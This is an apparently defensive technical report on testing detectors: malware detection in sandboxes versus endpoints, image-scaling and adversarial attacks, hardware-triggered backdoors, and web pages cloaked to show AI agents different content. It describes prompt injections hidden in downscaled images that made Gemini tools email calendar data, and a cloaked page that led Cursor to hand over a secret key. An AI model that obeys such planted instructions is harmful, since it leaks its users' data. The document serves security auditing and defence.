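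In practice the result could be worse than 17%. Kaya and colleagues trained many versions of each detector and averaged the results of the 20 that did best on the endpoint test. A firm with no endpoint data would have to choose a version by its sandbox results, and the versions that did best on their own sandbox caught only 11% on endpoints. It also couldn't set its threshold to give exactly 1% false positives on endpoints, since that requires traces of harmless programs running there.

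On the other hand, a behavioural detector is usually the last of several defences, and these rates apply only to programs that got past the others. Suppose the earlier defences stop 95% of malware. A behavioural detector that catches 17% of the rest raises the total to 95.9%, and one that catches 49% raises it to 97.5%. The better detector still allows almost 40% fewer infections than the other.

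### Why the detectors do worse on endpoints

Part of the drop comes from the mix of malware, because earlier defences remove the easy cases before they reach the detector on an endpoint. When Kaya and colleagues matched the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to the mix on endpoints, the true-positive rate fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, even though every trace still came from the sandbox. Malware that fits no known family is especially hard to detect, and it made up 23.8% of the malicious programs in the endpoint test but 4.8% in the sandbox test.

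The harmless programs in the endpoint test were also harder to classify. Almost 8% of them came from Microsoft, and nearly all of those were updates to Windows' own antivirus program. These updates change sensitive parts of the system, and the endpoint-trained detector gave them about two and a half times the average score for harmless traces.

Moving from sandbox traces to endpoint traces accounts for the rest of the drop, from 63.2% to 16.7%. The researchers measured how much traces differ using the normalised compression distance:

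NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the size of trace x after compression, and C(xy) is the size of both traces compressed together. If two traces have much in common, the second adds little to the compressed file. For example, if the traces compress to 100 and 120 kilobytes separately and 150 together, the distance is (150 − 100) / 120, or about 0.42. The distance is close to 0 for identical traces and close to 1 for unrelated ones.

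| Software | Within the first sandbox | Between endpoints | Between the first sandbox and endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry (ransomware) | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Emotet (banking malware) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Roblox (games) | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Opera (web browser) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Opera's developers have no reason to hide its behavior from a sandbox, yet its traces changed at least as much as the malware's. A program's behavior depends on how people use it and what else is on the computer. On endpoints, for instance, Roblox's launcher either downloaded a long list of files or started a game. In one sandbox it wrote a log file and stopped, probably because it couldn't reach the internet.

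A detector can also learn false clues from a sandbox. One of the two sandboxes had a web browser installed, and viruses that attach themselves to other programs infected it. The browser's name appeared in the traces of 9% of that sandbox's training programs, all of them malicious. On endpoints, it appeared in the traces of 0.2% of programs, all of them harmless. The researchers found over 100 such features.

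Deliberate evasion contributes by producing very short traces in the sandbox. Programs that did almost nothing there were usually malware, so the detector learned to give them high scores. On endpoints, short traces were no more likely than others to be malicious. To estimate the effect, Kaya and colleagues took 30 malware families and treated a family as probably evasive if its traces were shorter in the sandbox than on endpoints.

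| Malware families | Caught in the sandbox | Caught on endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 9 probably evasive | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| 21 others | 83.0% | 23.3% |

Evasion made malware easier to detect in the sandbox test, which inflated the detector's score. But the detector's performance also fell by about 60 points between the sandbox and endpoints on the other 21 families. On endpoints, the two groups differ by only three points, which could be chance because one group has 49 programs and the other has 120. Trace length is a crude sign of evasion, so some of the 21 families may also have been evading detection. Even so, the figures suggest that much of the drop from sandbox to endpoints is due to ordinary distribution shift.

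Another test supports this. The researchers used a tool that rejects inputs unlike the training data, and set it to reject 10% of traces from the training sandbox. It rejected 53% of malicious endpoint traces, but also 39% of harmless ones. If evasion were the main reason endpoint traces differed from the training data, the tool should have rejected far fewer harmless ones.

### How much better training helps

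Kaya and colleagues tried to make the detector ignore differences between machines. Their method, invariant learning, uses two traces of the same program from different places. The network converts each trace into a list of numbers, z₁ and z₂, and training minimises

L = L_class + α · average of (−cos(z₁, z₂))

L_class is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong label. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the second term rewards the network for representing both traces in the same way. The weight α controls the strength of the second term. If α is too large, the network may represent every program alike.

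The sandbox-trained detector's true-positive rate on endpoints rose from 20.0% to 21.6% when the researchers paired traces from the two sandboxes. The endpoint-trained detector's rate rose from 50.6% to 51.8% when they paired traces from different customers' computers. Both starting rates already included another improvement. The first detector's training data matched the endpoints' mix of malware families, and the second detector used "soft" labels between 0 and 1 for programs that only some antivirus engines flagged.

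With all these changes, the two detectors would catch about 22 and 52 of the 100 malicious programs in the earlier example, instead of 17 and 49. The gain from invariant learning alone is uncertain. The endpoint test had about 400 malicious programs, so 1.6 points is about six programs, and the researchers chose the value of α that scored best on that same test.

Endpoint data helped far more. A detector trained on a quarter of it, with roughly 125 malicious programs, caught 35% of malware. The sandbox-trained detector did about half as well, despite training on over 46,000 malicious programs. The detection rate rose to 41% with half the endpoint data and 46% with all of it, so more data would probably help, but with diminishing returns. A firm with very few endpoint traces can start from a sandbox-trained detector and retrain only its last layer, which beat training from scratch by three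 to five points when endpoint data was scarce.

The traces date from 2018 and come from one vendor's customers. Malware and sandboxes have both changed since then, so the exact rates may be out of date. But harmless software still varies from computer to computer, and the last defence still has to deal with the hard cases that earlier ones miss.

### Can missing AI software give a sandbox away?

Sandboxes also lack much of the software that people install. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026), by the researchers who tried the 228 known checks, tested whether malware could use this difference to recognise a sandbox. AI coding assistants and tools for running language models leave folders, settings and background services on a computer. The researchers compiled 450 such traces from the files of open-source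 AI projects and looked for them on seven sandbox platforms and on three Windows 11 computers with AI tools installed.

Twelve traces appeared on the real computers but in none of the sandboxes. Traditional checks for virtual machines did not help distinguish the real computers from the sandboxes. On average, 9.1% of 269 such checks gave a positive result on the real computers, compared with 1.9 to 7.6% in the sandboxes, partly because Windows 11 turns on some virtualisation features by default.

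The study is good evidence that sandboxes lacked these traces in February 2026, because it covered seven platforms, some of which run several different sandboxes. It is weak evidence about real computers, because the three machines had identical hardware, the researchers chose them for their AI software, and each test ran only once on each machine. Sui and colleagues call the machines a proof of concept rather than a sample of the population. Even if they had been a random sample, finding the traces on all three would be compatible with as few as 37% of all computers having them.

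The three computers had about 8, 15 and 45 of the 450 traces, while the sandbox with the most had about 6. The number of traces therefore barely separates that sandbox from the computer with the fewest, so the argument that sandboxes differ from real computers depends on which traces are present.

In a further experiment, the researchers installed AI software on a clean computer in 214 steps. The share of traces present, from a larger list of about 4,100, rose from 0.6% to 17.8%, while the results of the virtual-machine checks hardly changed. This confirms that the software leaves these traces. But before the first installation, this real computer had none of the twelve telltale traces either, so malware that ran only where it found them would also skip real machines without AI software. That might suit an attacker who targets software developers, but not one who wants as many victims as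 possible. The researchers do not claim that malware already uses these checks, though some malware has checked for a graphics processor before running.

They also tested whether a sandbox could fake the traces by adding empty folders, then settings, network services, software packages and finally data files. Simple presence checks found up to 41.8% of the 450 traces on the disguised machine, compared with 0.7% before the additions. But a few lines of code that examined the contents, for example by checking whether a service replied properly, identified all four fakes they tested. They conclude that convincing imitation takes much more effort than detecting a poor one, because the imitated software has to work and stay up to date.

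That comparison applies to fakes, but an operator can install the real tools instead. The first nine installations in the 214-step experiment covered most of the tools that leave the twelve traces. An operator could save a sandbox with those tools installed and restore it for each run, so the main ongoing work would be regular updates. Whether malware would then treat the sandbox as a real computer is untested.

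### Running the comparison

An auditor should run each sample in at least two differently configured sandboxes and on an isolated physical computer. *Evasive Windows Malware* (2020) describes comparing sandboxes with each other and with a physical machine as ways to find evasive malware. Varying the internet access, installed software, system language and length of the run, one at a time where possible, helps to identify what caused a change in behaviour. The auditor should also run harmless programs under the same conditions, as controls.

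One run per environment may not be enough. MITRE describes malware called Mini Shai-Hulud that has a one-in-six chance of wiping a computer in a targeted country. An analyst whose sandbox matched the target would need 17 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the wipe at least once.

The distance between traces is a poor sign of evasion by itself. Between Kaya and colleagues' two sandboxes, the average distance was 0.43 for Opera and 0.28 for WannaCry, so a cut-off of 0.4 would flag the browser and miss the ransomware. Correcting for each program's normal variation within a sandbox would make the problem worse, because Opera's was so small. The auditor has to look at which actions differ. A program that encrypts documents on the physical computer but not in the sandbox is far more suspicious than one that creates different temporary files.

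Programs that stop early deserve a second run. Sui and colleagues' tool for getting past evasion checks, ABLE, gives a language model the list of instructions the program executed before it stopped. The model proposes a rule that makes the sandbox skip the check or reverse its result. The sandbox runs the program again, and if it still stops early, the model uses the outcome to write a new rule. (A language model that reads material from malware can also encounter text planted to mislead it.)

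ABLE got past the stopping point in 79% of 334 malware samples, and 29.5% of the successes needed at least one revised rule. A sample counted as a success if the rule took effect and the program ran further than before, even if it didn't reach its payload. ABLE can't supply the missing key to an encrypted payload.

A program may also exit early for reasons other than evasion, such as lacking internet access or a file it needs. Sui and colleagues give the example of StealC, a data-stealing program that stops running after a fixed date because the criminal customer's licence has expired. An old sample can therefore look evasive in any environment, including a real victim's computer.

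The firm should mark the traces that ended early, train the detector with and without them, and compare the two versions on endpoint data. Discarding all the traces that ended early could waste information. Kaya and colleagues found that WannaCry traces without any known sign of infection got an average score of 52% from their endpoint-trained detector, compared with 13% for harmless traces.

If the firm has too little endpoint data to choose between versions of a detector, it can test them on a sandbox it didn't use for training. In five of Kaya and colleagues' six comparisons, results from such a sandbox predicted the versions' ranking on endpoints better than results from the training sandbox did.

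The final test should use traces collected from real users' computers, with their agreement, that are more recent than the training data. It should include only programs that got past the earlier defences, and keep the borderline cases. When Kaya and colleagues left those cases out, the endpoint-trained detector's true-positive rate rose from 49.5% to 66.9% without any improvement in the detector. The firm should set the threshold on one group of harmless endpoint programs and measure the false-positive rate on another. With 400 malicious programs, a true-positive rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Researchers without access to such data can submit a detector to Kaya and colleagues, who offer to test it on their 2018 endpoint traces.

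## Checking how processing changes an input before the detector sees it

Cameras, phone apps and servers process a picture before it reaches a detector, and servers often resize it because many models accept only one size. The model scores the processed picture, p(x), while a person who opens the upload looks at the original, x. Attackers can exploit differences between the two, but processing can also remove the change an attack depends on.

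### How resizing can swap one picture for another

Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest way to shrink a picture, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the rest. Shrinking by a factor of k per side uses only 1/k² of the pixels. Reducing 8×8 pixels to 2×2, for example, uses 4 of the 64. An attacker who changes those four pixels controls the whole small picture, while a person still sees the original in the other 60.

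*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described an attack using pictures that turn into different ones when software shrinks them. Xiao, Chen and colleagues automated this attack against common software in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). They also misled image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, which kept their scaling methods and sizes hidden.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained why the attack works on some scaling methods and not others. Shrinking a picture means sampling it at regular intervals. If the picture contains detail finer than the samples can capture, very different pictures can produce the same samples, an effect known as aliasing. The attacker creates that effect on purpose by solving

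minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

where S is the picture a person should see, T is the one the model should receive, Δ is the change to S, and ε is a small tolerance.

How well the attacker can hide Δ depends on the share of pixels that the scaling method uses. For a square picture, that share is at most (σ/β)², where β is the shrinking factor and σ is the width, in pixels, of the window that the method combines into each new pixel.

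| Scaling method | Window width σ | Most pixels used at β = 4 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1% |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 25% | 4% |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 | 100% | 16% |
| Area (plain average) | β | 100% | 100% |

The attacker chooses the size of the upload, so they can increase the scaling ratio β until the changed pixels are sparse enough to hide. The same scaling method can be safe in one software library and unsafe in another. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed windows for bilinear and bicubic scaling, while Pillow widened the window as β grew. When they showed attack images to 36 people, most of the images for OpenCV and TensorFlow went unnoticed once β exceeded 5, but people always spotted the hidden picture with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling.

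When the researchers adapted their attacks to area scaling, the model still received the target picture every time, but the attacks had to overwrite so much of the original that the target became visible. This makes them unsuitable for getting a forgery past a detector, because the forgery also has to fool whoever looks at it afterwards.

### Why the attacker has to learn the scaling method

A scaling attack requires no knowledge of the model. If the small picture is a perfect image of something harmless, any accurate model will label it harmless. In the identity-document example, such an attack would probably defeat both models on the phone route, so hiding which model runs there would not help.

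The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size. Suppose one library copies the top-left pixel of each 4×4 block and another copies a pixel near the middle. An attack built for the first library changes pixels that the second never uses, so the second produces an ordinary small copy of the original. Quiring and colleagues point out that common libraries offer only a few methods, so an attacker can find the right one in a few attempts.

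The security firm Trail of Bits had to identify how several AI products scale images. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes sending each product pictures with fine patterns and inferring the scaling method from the distortions. The firm then hid instructions in pictures so that the text became readable only after the product shrank them, which makes the attack a prompt injection. It worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on a phone and the AI service Genspark, among others. In the command-line test, the hidden text made the tool email the user's calendar data to an attacker. The tool showed no preview of the picture and was configured to approve such actions automatically.

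These were demonstrations, so they give no success rates. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports success rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its program adjusted each picture according to the model's replies and succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for fixed pictures. An attacker who can keep querying a service may therefore need to know less in advance about how it scales pictures.

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) argued that these attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some default settings are vulnerable. Quiring and colleagues' results support this claim for scaling itself. The later attacks on deployed products suggest that the remedy is easy but companies often don't apply it.

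### Attacks that survive printing

Most perturbations depend on exact pixel values, so printing or compression can destroy them. To make one survive, an attacker can optimise it over many simulated versions of the processing, a method called expectation over transformation:

maximise the average over t of L(m(t(x + δ)), y)

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or brightness change, δ is the perturbation, y is the correct label, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. A perturbation that works for only one version of the processing scores badly on the average.

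Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025), in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, tested this on a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document. They altered scans of 20 documents, reprinted them on the same printer and rescanned them. This is an unusually hard test for the attacker because reprinting weakens the perturbation and restores the printer's characteristic marks. For one attack, they trained neural networks to imitate printing and scanning and included these networks among the transformations.

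| Transformations used to build the attack | Success on patches of the digital file | Documents misattributed after reprinting | Similarity to the original before reprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2 of 20 | 36 dB |
| Rotation, brightness and similar changes | 96% | 5 of 20 | 20 dB |
| The same, plus simulated printing and scanning | 100% | 14 of 20 | 13 dB |

The last column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two pictures are more alike. Quiring and colleagues count a scaling attack as failed if this ratio is below 15 dB. The most durable attack here is below 15 dB, so it is too visible by their standard.

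The researchers also allowed changes of up to 0.4 per pixel value in the last attack, compared with 0.15 in the second. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the simulation and how much from the larger changes. In a second experiment, they printed pictures of cars with altered licence plates and photographed the prints with a phone. A detector missed 14 of 19 plates when the attack used the simulation and 11 of 19 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both experiments, the attacker had full access to the model.

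### Forged images after a social-media upload

Social-media platforms shrink and compress nearly everything people post, so a detector there rarely receives the file the attacker made. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested four detectors of AI-generated images on 750 real and 750 generated pictures from three collections. They used five attacks, none with access to the target detector's internals.

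They simulated the platforms' processing, because uploading such pictures to real ones could break the platforms' terms and would be hard to repeat. Medium processing shrank each picture to 75% of its size and compressed it to JPEG quality 50. High processing blurred the picture, halved its size, compressed it to quality 20 and added noise. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is guessing:

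| Attack | No processing | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| Built on one other detector | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| Built on the three other detectors | 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.500 |
| The same, with random resizing during optimisation | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.282 |
| One perturbation for every picture | 0.076 | 0.410 | 0.528 |
| Built by querying the target | 0.738 | 0.657 | 0.571 |

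Medium processing undid much of the damage from the single shared perturbation but almost none from the attack that used random resizing and so was in effect tuned on resized pictures.

An AUC near zero exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the researchers also altered the real pictures to make them look generated. Someone posting forgeries would alter only the forgeries. The detectors' accuracy is a better measure of the risk. Under the strongest attack, they classified 10.2% of pictures correctly after medium processing. Half the pictures were generated, so the detectors caught at most 20.4% of those, even if they misclassified every real picture.

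Processing also made the detectors less accurate when there was no attack. At a 5% false-positive rate, they caught 59.7% of generated pictures before processing, 48.5% after medium processing and 34.8% after high processing. The loss varied greatly between detectors. High processing lowered one detector's AUC from 0.914 to 0.897 and another's from 0.856 to 0.468, which is slightly worse than guessing.

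An attacker can therefore use ordinary image editing as an attack. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned advice from public websites into 156 image-processing tools, without using feedback from any detector. They ran the tools on 105 generated pictures, trying up to five settings of each tool per picture. A tool that imitates printing and rescanning got 25 of 99 pictures past one detector but 4 of 101 past another. Most tools had little effect, and average success rates ranged from 3 to 23% depending on the detector. The best tool for each detector, however, succeeded on 25 to 100% of the pictures that detector had originally caught.

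Recompressing every upload, which defenders sometimes hope will destroy hidden attacks, may not be enough. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested heavy JPEG compression, and separately halving and restoring the resolution, against instructions written into images. Without defences, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on two models and 85% on a third. Neither kind of processing brought the rate close to zero on all three.

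### When only the arithmetic changes

Two computers can give different answers even when they run the same model on identical pixels. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result, and different chips add in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example calculation whose exact answer is 1. One Nvidia chip returned 0.99999994 and another 0.99999905. Such differences rarely change a label by chance. But someone who can tamper with the model can move its decision boundary very close to a chosen picture, so that the label depends on the chip. This worked in over 90% of attempts for almost every pair of the five chip configurations tested.

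Converting a model to run faster can change far more decisions. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and one text classifier with four common tools. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision. Some versions that stored numbers as 8-bit integers lost accuracy noticeably. The others, all from two of the image classifiers, kept their accuracy but changed 2.4 to 4.1% of decisions. One of these corrected 102 of the original model's errors on 7,854 pictures but introduced 114 new ones, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points and an accuracy test would have missed the change.

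An attacker can also look for inputs that exploit these differences without changing the model. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) made pictures that one model labelled differently depending on which mathematical library it used, as described in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*. They assumed full access to the model and the libraries, so this attack is a less likely threat than a scaling attack.

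The same differences can reveal the platform. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) identified hardware and software from tiny deviations in a model's outputs, and used specially made borderline inputs to tell machines apart by the label alone. *FloatDoor* (2026) compared a language model's internal values on 23 platforms and could distinguish all but two of the 253 possible pairs. Outsiders don't normally receive those internal values, so this result is better evidence that platforms are distinctive than that an outsider could easily identify one.

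### Four checks, and what they miss

An operator can start by saving the exact input that the model receives, after all resizing and conversion, and comparing it with the upload. For a model that takes 224×224 colour pictures, each saved input takes up about 150 kilobytes uncompressed, so 100,000 pictures a day would take up about 15 gigabytes. A person comparing the two pictures side by side will recognise a scaling attack at once but miss a perturbation too faint to see. Operators who send pictures to another company's model can't record processing that happens there. Trail of Bits recommends showing users the processed picture and asking them to confirm before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

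Replacing a vulnerable scaling method with area scaling removes the easiest attack. Area scaling takes longer than nearest-neighbour scaling and can blur the fine detail that some forgery detectors rely on, so the operator should measure accuracy again and perhaps retrain the detector. The operator must make this change at every step that shrinks the picture. If the phone app uses nearest-neighbour scaling, area scaling on the server can't prevent the attack, because the app has already discarded the original pixels.

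If blurring is a problem, the operator can keep the old shrinking method but first repair the pixels it uses. Quiring and colleagues replaced each of those pixels with the median of its neighbours. This restored the original label for at least 99.6% of attack images and preserved it for about 99% of ordinary ones. The repair took roughly a tenth as long as running their classifier, though the time grows with the square of the shrinking factor. Trail of Bits prefers to avoid shrinking by limiting the size of uploads, but an operator whose model takes 224×224 images would then have to reject almost every phone photo. None of these measures stops a perturbation that works at the model's input size.

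Comparing verdicts across processing paths covers more kinds of attack. The operator runs the detector on the same upload at full size, after the phone app's processing, and after recompression, then checks whether the verdict changes. For a language model, the test can follow *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), which checks whether an instruction affects the reply to the resized picture but not the reply to the original.

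Checking three paths requires running the model three times per upload, and many differences between the results will be innocent. In Mavali and colleagues' test, medium processing alone reduced the detection rate for generated pictures by 11 percentage points. The operator therefore needs a baseline for each path, as when comparing models. The comparison also misses attacks that work on every path, such as the one built with random resizing.

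Finally, the operator should test the whole pipeline whenever an app, library, number format or chip changes. Rane recommends using a fixed set of the 200 inputs on which the original model was least certain. For a detector, these would be the inputs with scores closest to the threshold η. In Rane's tests, at least one of the 200 decisions changed in each of the 46 versions that altered 0.5% or more of decisions overall, and none changed in the 35 exact conversions. With three upload routes, two models and two number formats, the operator would need 2,400 runs, which takes little compute. But the set contains no attacks, so the operator should add known malicious inputs and send them through the real apps rather than straight to the model. Printing and photographing a sample takes staff time, so it makes sense mainly where users submit photographs of paper documents. Even with these additions,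 a tampered model that fails only on a picture its attacker chose would almost certainly pass.

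## Finding web pages that show AI systems different content

Web pages are harder to check than pictures because a server that uses cloaking recognises the visitor at each request and then chooses which version of the page to send.

A website can recognise visitors by their network address or by how they behave on the page. The easiest method is to read the User-Agent header, a line in each request that names the browser or bot. The server can then use a single rule to send one page to requests that name ChatGPT and another to all other requests.

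### Phishing sites that hide from scanners

Most phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake login pages, include cloaking code to hide the pages from security scanners. Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025), in *PhishParrot*, cite research that found it in 2,831 of 2,933 kits. The techniques are mostly basic. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) examined 1,300 kits and found that their evasion methods had barely changed over the years.

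Measurements of live sites give lower figures. Nakano and colleagues report that a system called CrawlPhish examined 112,005 phishing sites in 2018 and 2019, and that the share using cloaking rose from 23.3% to 33.7% over 14 months. CrawlPhish checked only for cloaking code that runs in the visitor's browser. Many phishing kits run this code on the server, so the true share was probably higher.

Oest, Safaei and colleagues, in *PhishFarm* (2019), measured how much cloaking helps. They put 2,380 phishing sites of their own online and reported them to ten anti-phishing organisations. Each site in *PhishFarm* used one of six request filters based on real kits. A keynote talk at SecWeb summarised the results:

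| | No cloaking | Cloaking |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that security crawlers managed to read | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| Sites that ended up on a blocklist | 49.4% | 23.0% |
| Average time until blocklisting | 126 minutes | 238 minutes |

The average delay understates the benefit to the attacker, because it leaves out the 77% of cloaked sites that never reached a blocklist.

A scanner can try to look like a victim, but it has to know which victims the site targets. PhishParrot uses a language model to guess this. The system first makes a simple visit and records the site's registration details, network traffic and page structure. It then searches a database for similar sites and gives the model records of up to five earlier visits that reached a phishing page and up to five that did not. The model suggests a browser, a country and a type of network, and PhishParrot visits again with those settings.

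Nakano and colleagues tested it on 32,487 suspicious links over 21 days and passed the pages to three phishing detectors. The table compares it with an ordinary scanner running in an American data centre:

| Detector | True-positive rate, ordinary scanner | With PhishParrot | False-positive rate, ordinary scanner | With PhishParrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatPhishDetector | 61.9% | 95.0% | 47.6% | 10.4% |
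| VisualPhishnet | 46.4% | 86.5% | 44.8% | 17.1% |
| StackModel | 53.9% | 89.9% | 54.6% | 16.5% |

Cloaking could explain why the ordinary scanner missed so many phishing sites, but not its false positives, since a harmless site has no reason to show a scanner something that looks like phishing. Something else must have differed between the two systems, so defeating cloaking probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The figures reported for one baseline, StackModel with the ordinary scanner, are also arithmetically impossible, because its overall accuracy (54.6%) should lie between its accuracy on phishing sites (53.9%) and on harmless ones (45.4%).

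The test also can't measure the best-hidden sites. It counted a link as phishing only if at least five of the roughly 90 security engines on VirusTotal flagged it, so a site that evaded nearly all of them counted as harmless.

PhishParrot takes about 17 seconds and costs about a fifth of a cent per link, and it produced 91 different combinations of settings. Those settings imitated ordinary browsers, so a site that shows AI agents a different page would have shown PhishParrot the one meant for people.

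### Two demonstrations with AI visitors

When the target is an AI agent, people get the harmless page, so a person who checks it sees nothing wrong.

SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two tests in which the AI security firm recognised visitors only by their User-Agent header. In the first, it built a website for a fictional designer that showed people an ordinary portfolio but gave AI tools a page accusing the designer of sabotaging products. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity detected the inconsistency.

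In the second test, Atlas scored five fictional job candidates from their online résumés. One candidate's site sent AI tools a version with inflated job titles and achievements. Atlas gave that candidate 88 out of 100 and ranked them first. When SPLX supplied the résumés that people would see, the same candidate got 26 and came last. The other four scores did not change, which suggests that the altered résumé caused the difference. SPLX reported one ranking for each condition, so the test doesn't show how often the trick would work.

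Both pages gave false information but contained no prompt injection, so training a model to ignore instructions in web pages would not have helped.

Zychlinski combined cloaking with an injection. Cursor, a coding assistant that can run commands on the user's computer, visited a test site that offered programming documentation. When the server detected the assistant, it sent a page with instructions to prove its identity by submitting a secret key stored on the user's computer. After receiving the key, the site supplied the real documentation, so the user would see a completed task. The attack worked with all three models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

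That test covered only one page on an internal site and used models from 2025. Cloaking can deliver and hide an injection, but the model still has to follow it, and the most robust models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition seldom did.

### What measurements in 2026 found

The clearest real case is a commercial one, described in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* (Schmalbach, 2026). Schmalbach requested pages from the magazine's site on one computer, changing only the User-Agent header. Requests that named Chrome, Safari or Google's search crawler returned the normal article, at about 303 kilobytes. Requests that named Anthropic's or Perplexity's crawlers, or OpenAI's search crawler, returned a 13-kilobyte text version.

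The text version of a page listing inventions contained questions and answers about a bank, written in the bank's marketing language, that were missing from the page for people. The text carried a "sponsored" label, but someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a bank may never learn that an advertisement influenced the answer.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measures how common it is for websites to show AI systems different content. The researchers requested pages from 4,705 of the most popular websites in October 2026, using 15 identities, and compared the results with what Chrome received. All the requests came from the researchers' own networks, so those naming a company's bot were imitations.

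| Name in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that sent different content |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User (Anthropic's page fetcher) | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI's page fetcher) | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI's training crawler) | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| Googlebot (Google's search crawler) | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Websites therefore refuse AI systems much more often than they show them different content. Most of the different content was not specific to AI systems, since the unknown bot received it almost as often.

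Only four sites added text that was addressed to AI systems and not sent to browsers, and none of them tried to steal anything. Two supplied documentation for coding agents, and one supplied an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, supplied a bank's sponsored text, which Chen and colleagues match to the case Schmalbach reported.

This is weak evidence about criminals, who are more likely to use obscure or newly registered domains than the web's most popular sites. The study would also usually miss a hostile server that sends the harmful page only after checking that the visitor's address belongs to the AI company.

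Readers can easily mistake demonstrations for real incidents. Chen and colleagues list "a defamatory biography" among recent reports of pages served only to AI systems, but their source is SPLX's test with the fictional designer. The other two items are Schmalbach's advertisements and a Cloudflare tool that traps unwanted crawlers. None of the three is evidence of a criminal attack on AI agents.

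Much of the text written for AI systems is also available to people. Chen and colleagues searched the AI versions of pages for phrases typical of such text and found matches on 77 sites, 76 of which sent browsers the same text. Some sites also publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI systems, and about 70 use it to tell models how to describe the site or which of its products to recommend. In a test with six models, 56.9% of answers matched such a request when it was in the file, compared with 50.0% when the researchers removed it. Telling the models to treat web content as untrusted did not remove the effect.

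### Comparing what different visitors receive

Help Net Security's *Stealthy attack serves poisoned web pages only to AI agents* distinguishes harmful text that is invisible on screen from server-side cloaking. A scanner that loads the version of a page served to people can find white text on a white background because the text is in the page's code. With server-side cloaking, the server leaves the harmful text out of that version, so scanning the page repeatedly as Chrome won't reveal it.

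Differential fetching means requesting the same page under several names and comparing the copies. Chen and colleagues request each page as Chrome, then under the other names in random order, then as Chrome again. The sequence takes one to two minutes. The browser software and network address stay the same throughout, so any systematic difference should come from the name.

Pages also change by themselves, so the method subtracts the difference between the two Chrome copies:

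Δ = min( d(B₁, A), d(B₂, A) ) − d(B₁, B₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the Chrome copies, A is the copy sent to the request using the AI name, and d measures how much two texts differ. It is the fraction of their distinct five-word sequences that appear in only one of the two texts.

Suppose a news page's two Chrome copies differ by 0.10 because its headlines rotate, and the AI copy differs from them by 0.12 and 0.14. Then Δ is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, which is below the study's minimum threshold of 0.05. If the Chrome copies had differed by 0.01, Δ would be 0.11 and the page would need a closer look.

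A 60-word instruction at the end of a 3,000-word page changes d by only about 0.02. To catch such small additions, the method also counts words in sentences that neither Chrome copy contains, and subtracts the number that normally change between visits. In tests with planted changes, Δ alone found 25% of them, the word count alone found 89%, and the two together found 97%, but only 42% of the smallest deletions.

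To measure false alarms, the researchers sent a third Chrome request at a random point in the sequence. Any difference in its response must be ordinary variation, so they set the thresholds to flag it on no more than 1% of sites. Without this calibration, a simple text comparison flagged the extra Chrome request on 7.2% of sites and requests using AI names on 7.7 to 8.9%, so nearly all of those flags would have been false alarms.

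An auditor who skips these controls can create even more false alarms. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 shop pages, five of which send AI agents different text. The auditor reads the human version in a logged-in browser in Paris, runs the agent from an American data centre, and flags every difference:

| Cause of the difference | Pages | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating advertisements | 70 | Request the page several times as a browser |
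| Prices or language that depend on location | 40 | Use the same address for every request |
| Recommendations based on earlier visits | 25 | Start each request with a fresh browser |
| Text meant for AI agents | 5 | |

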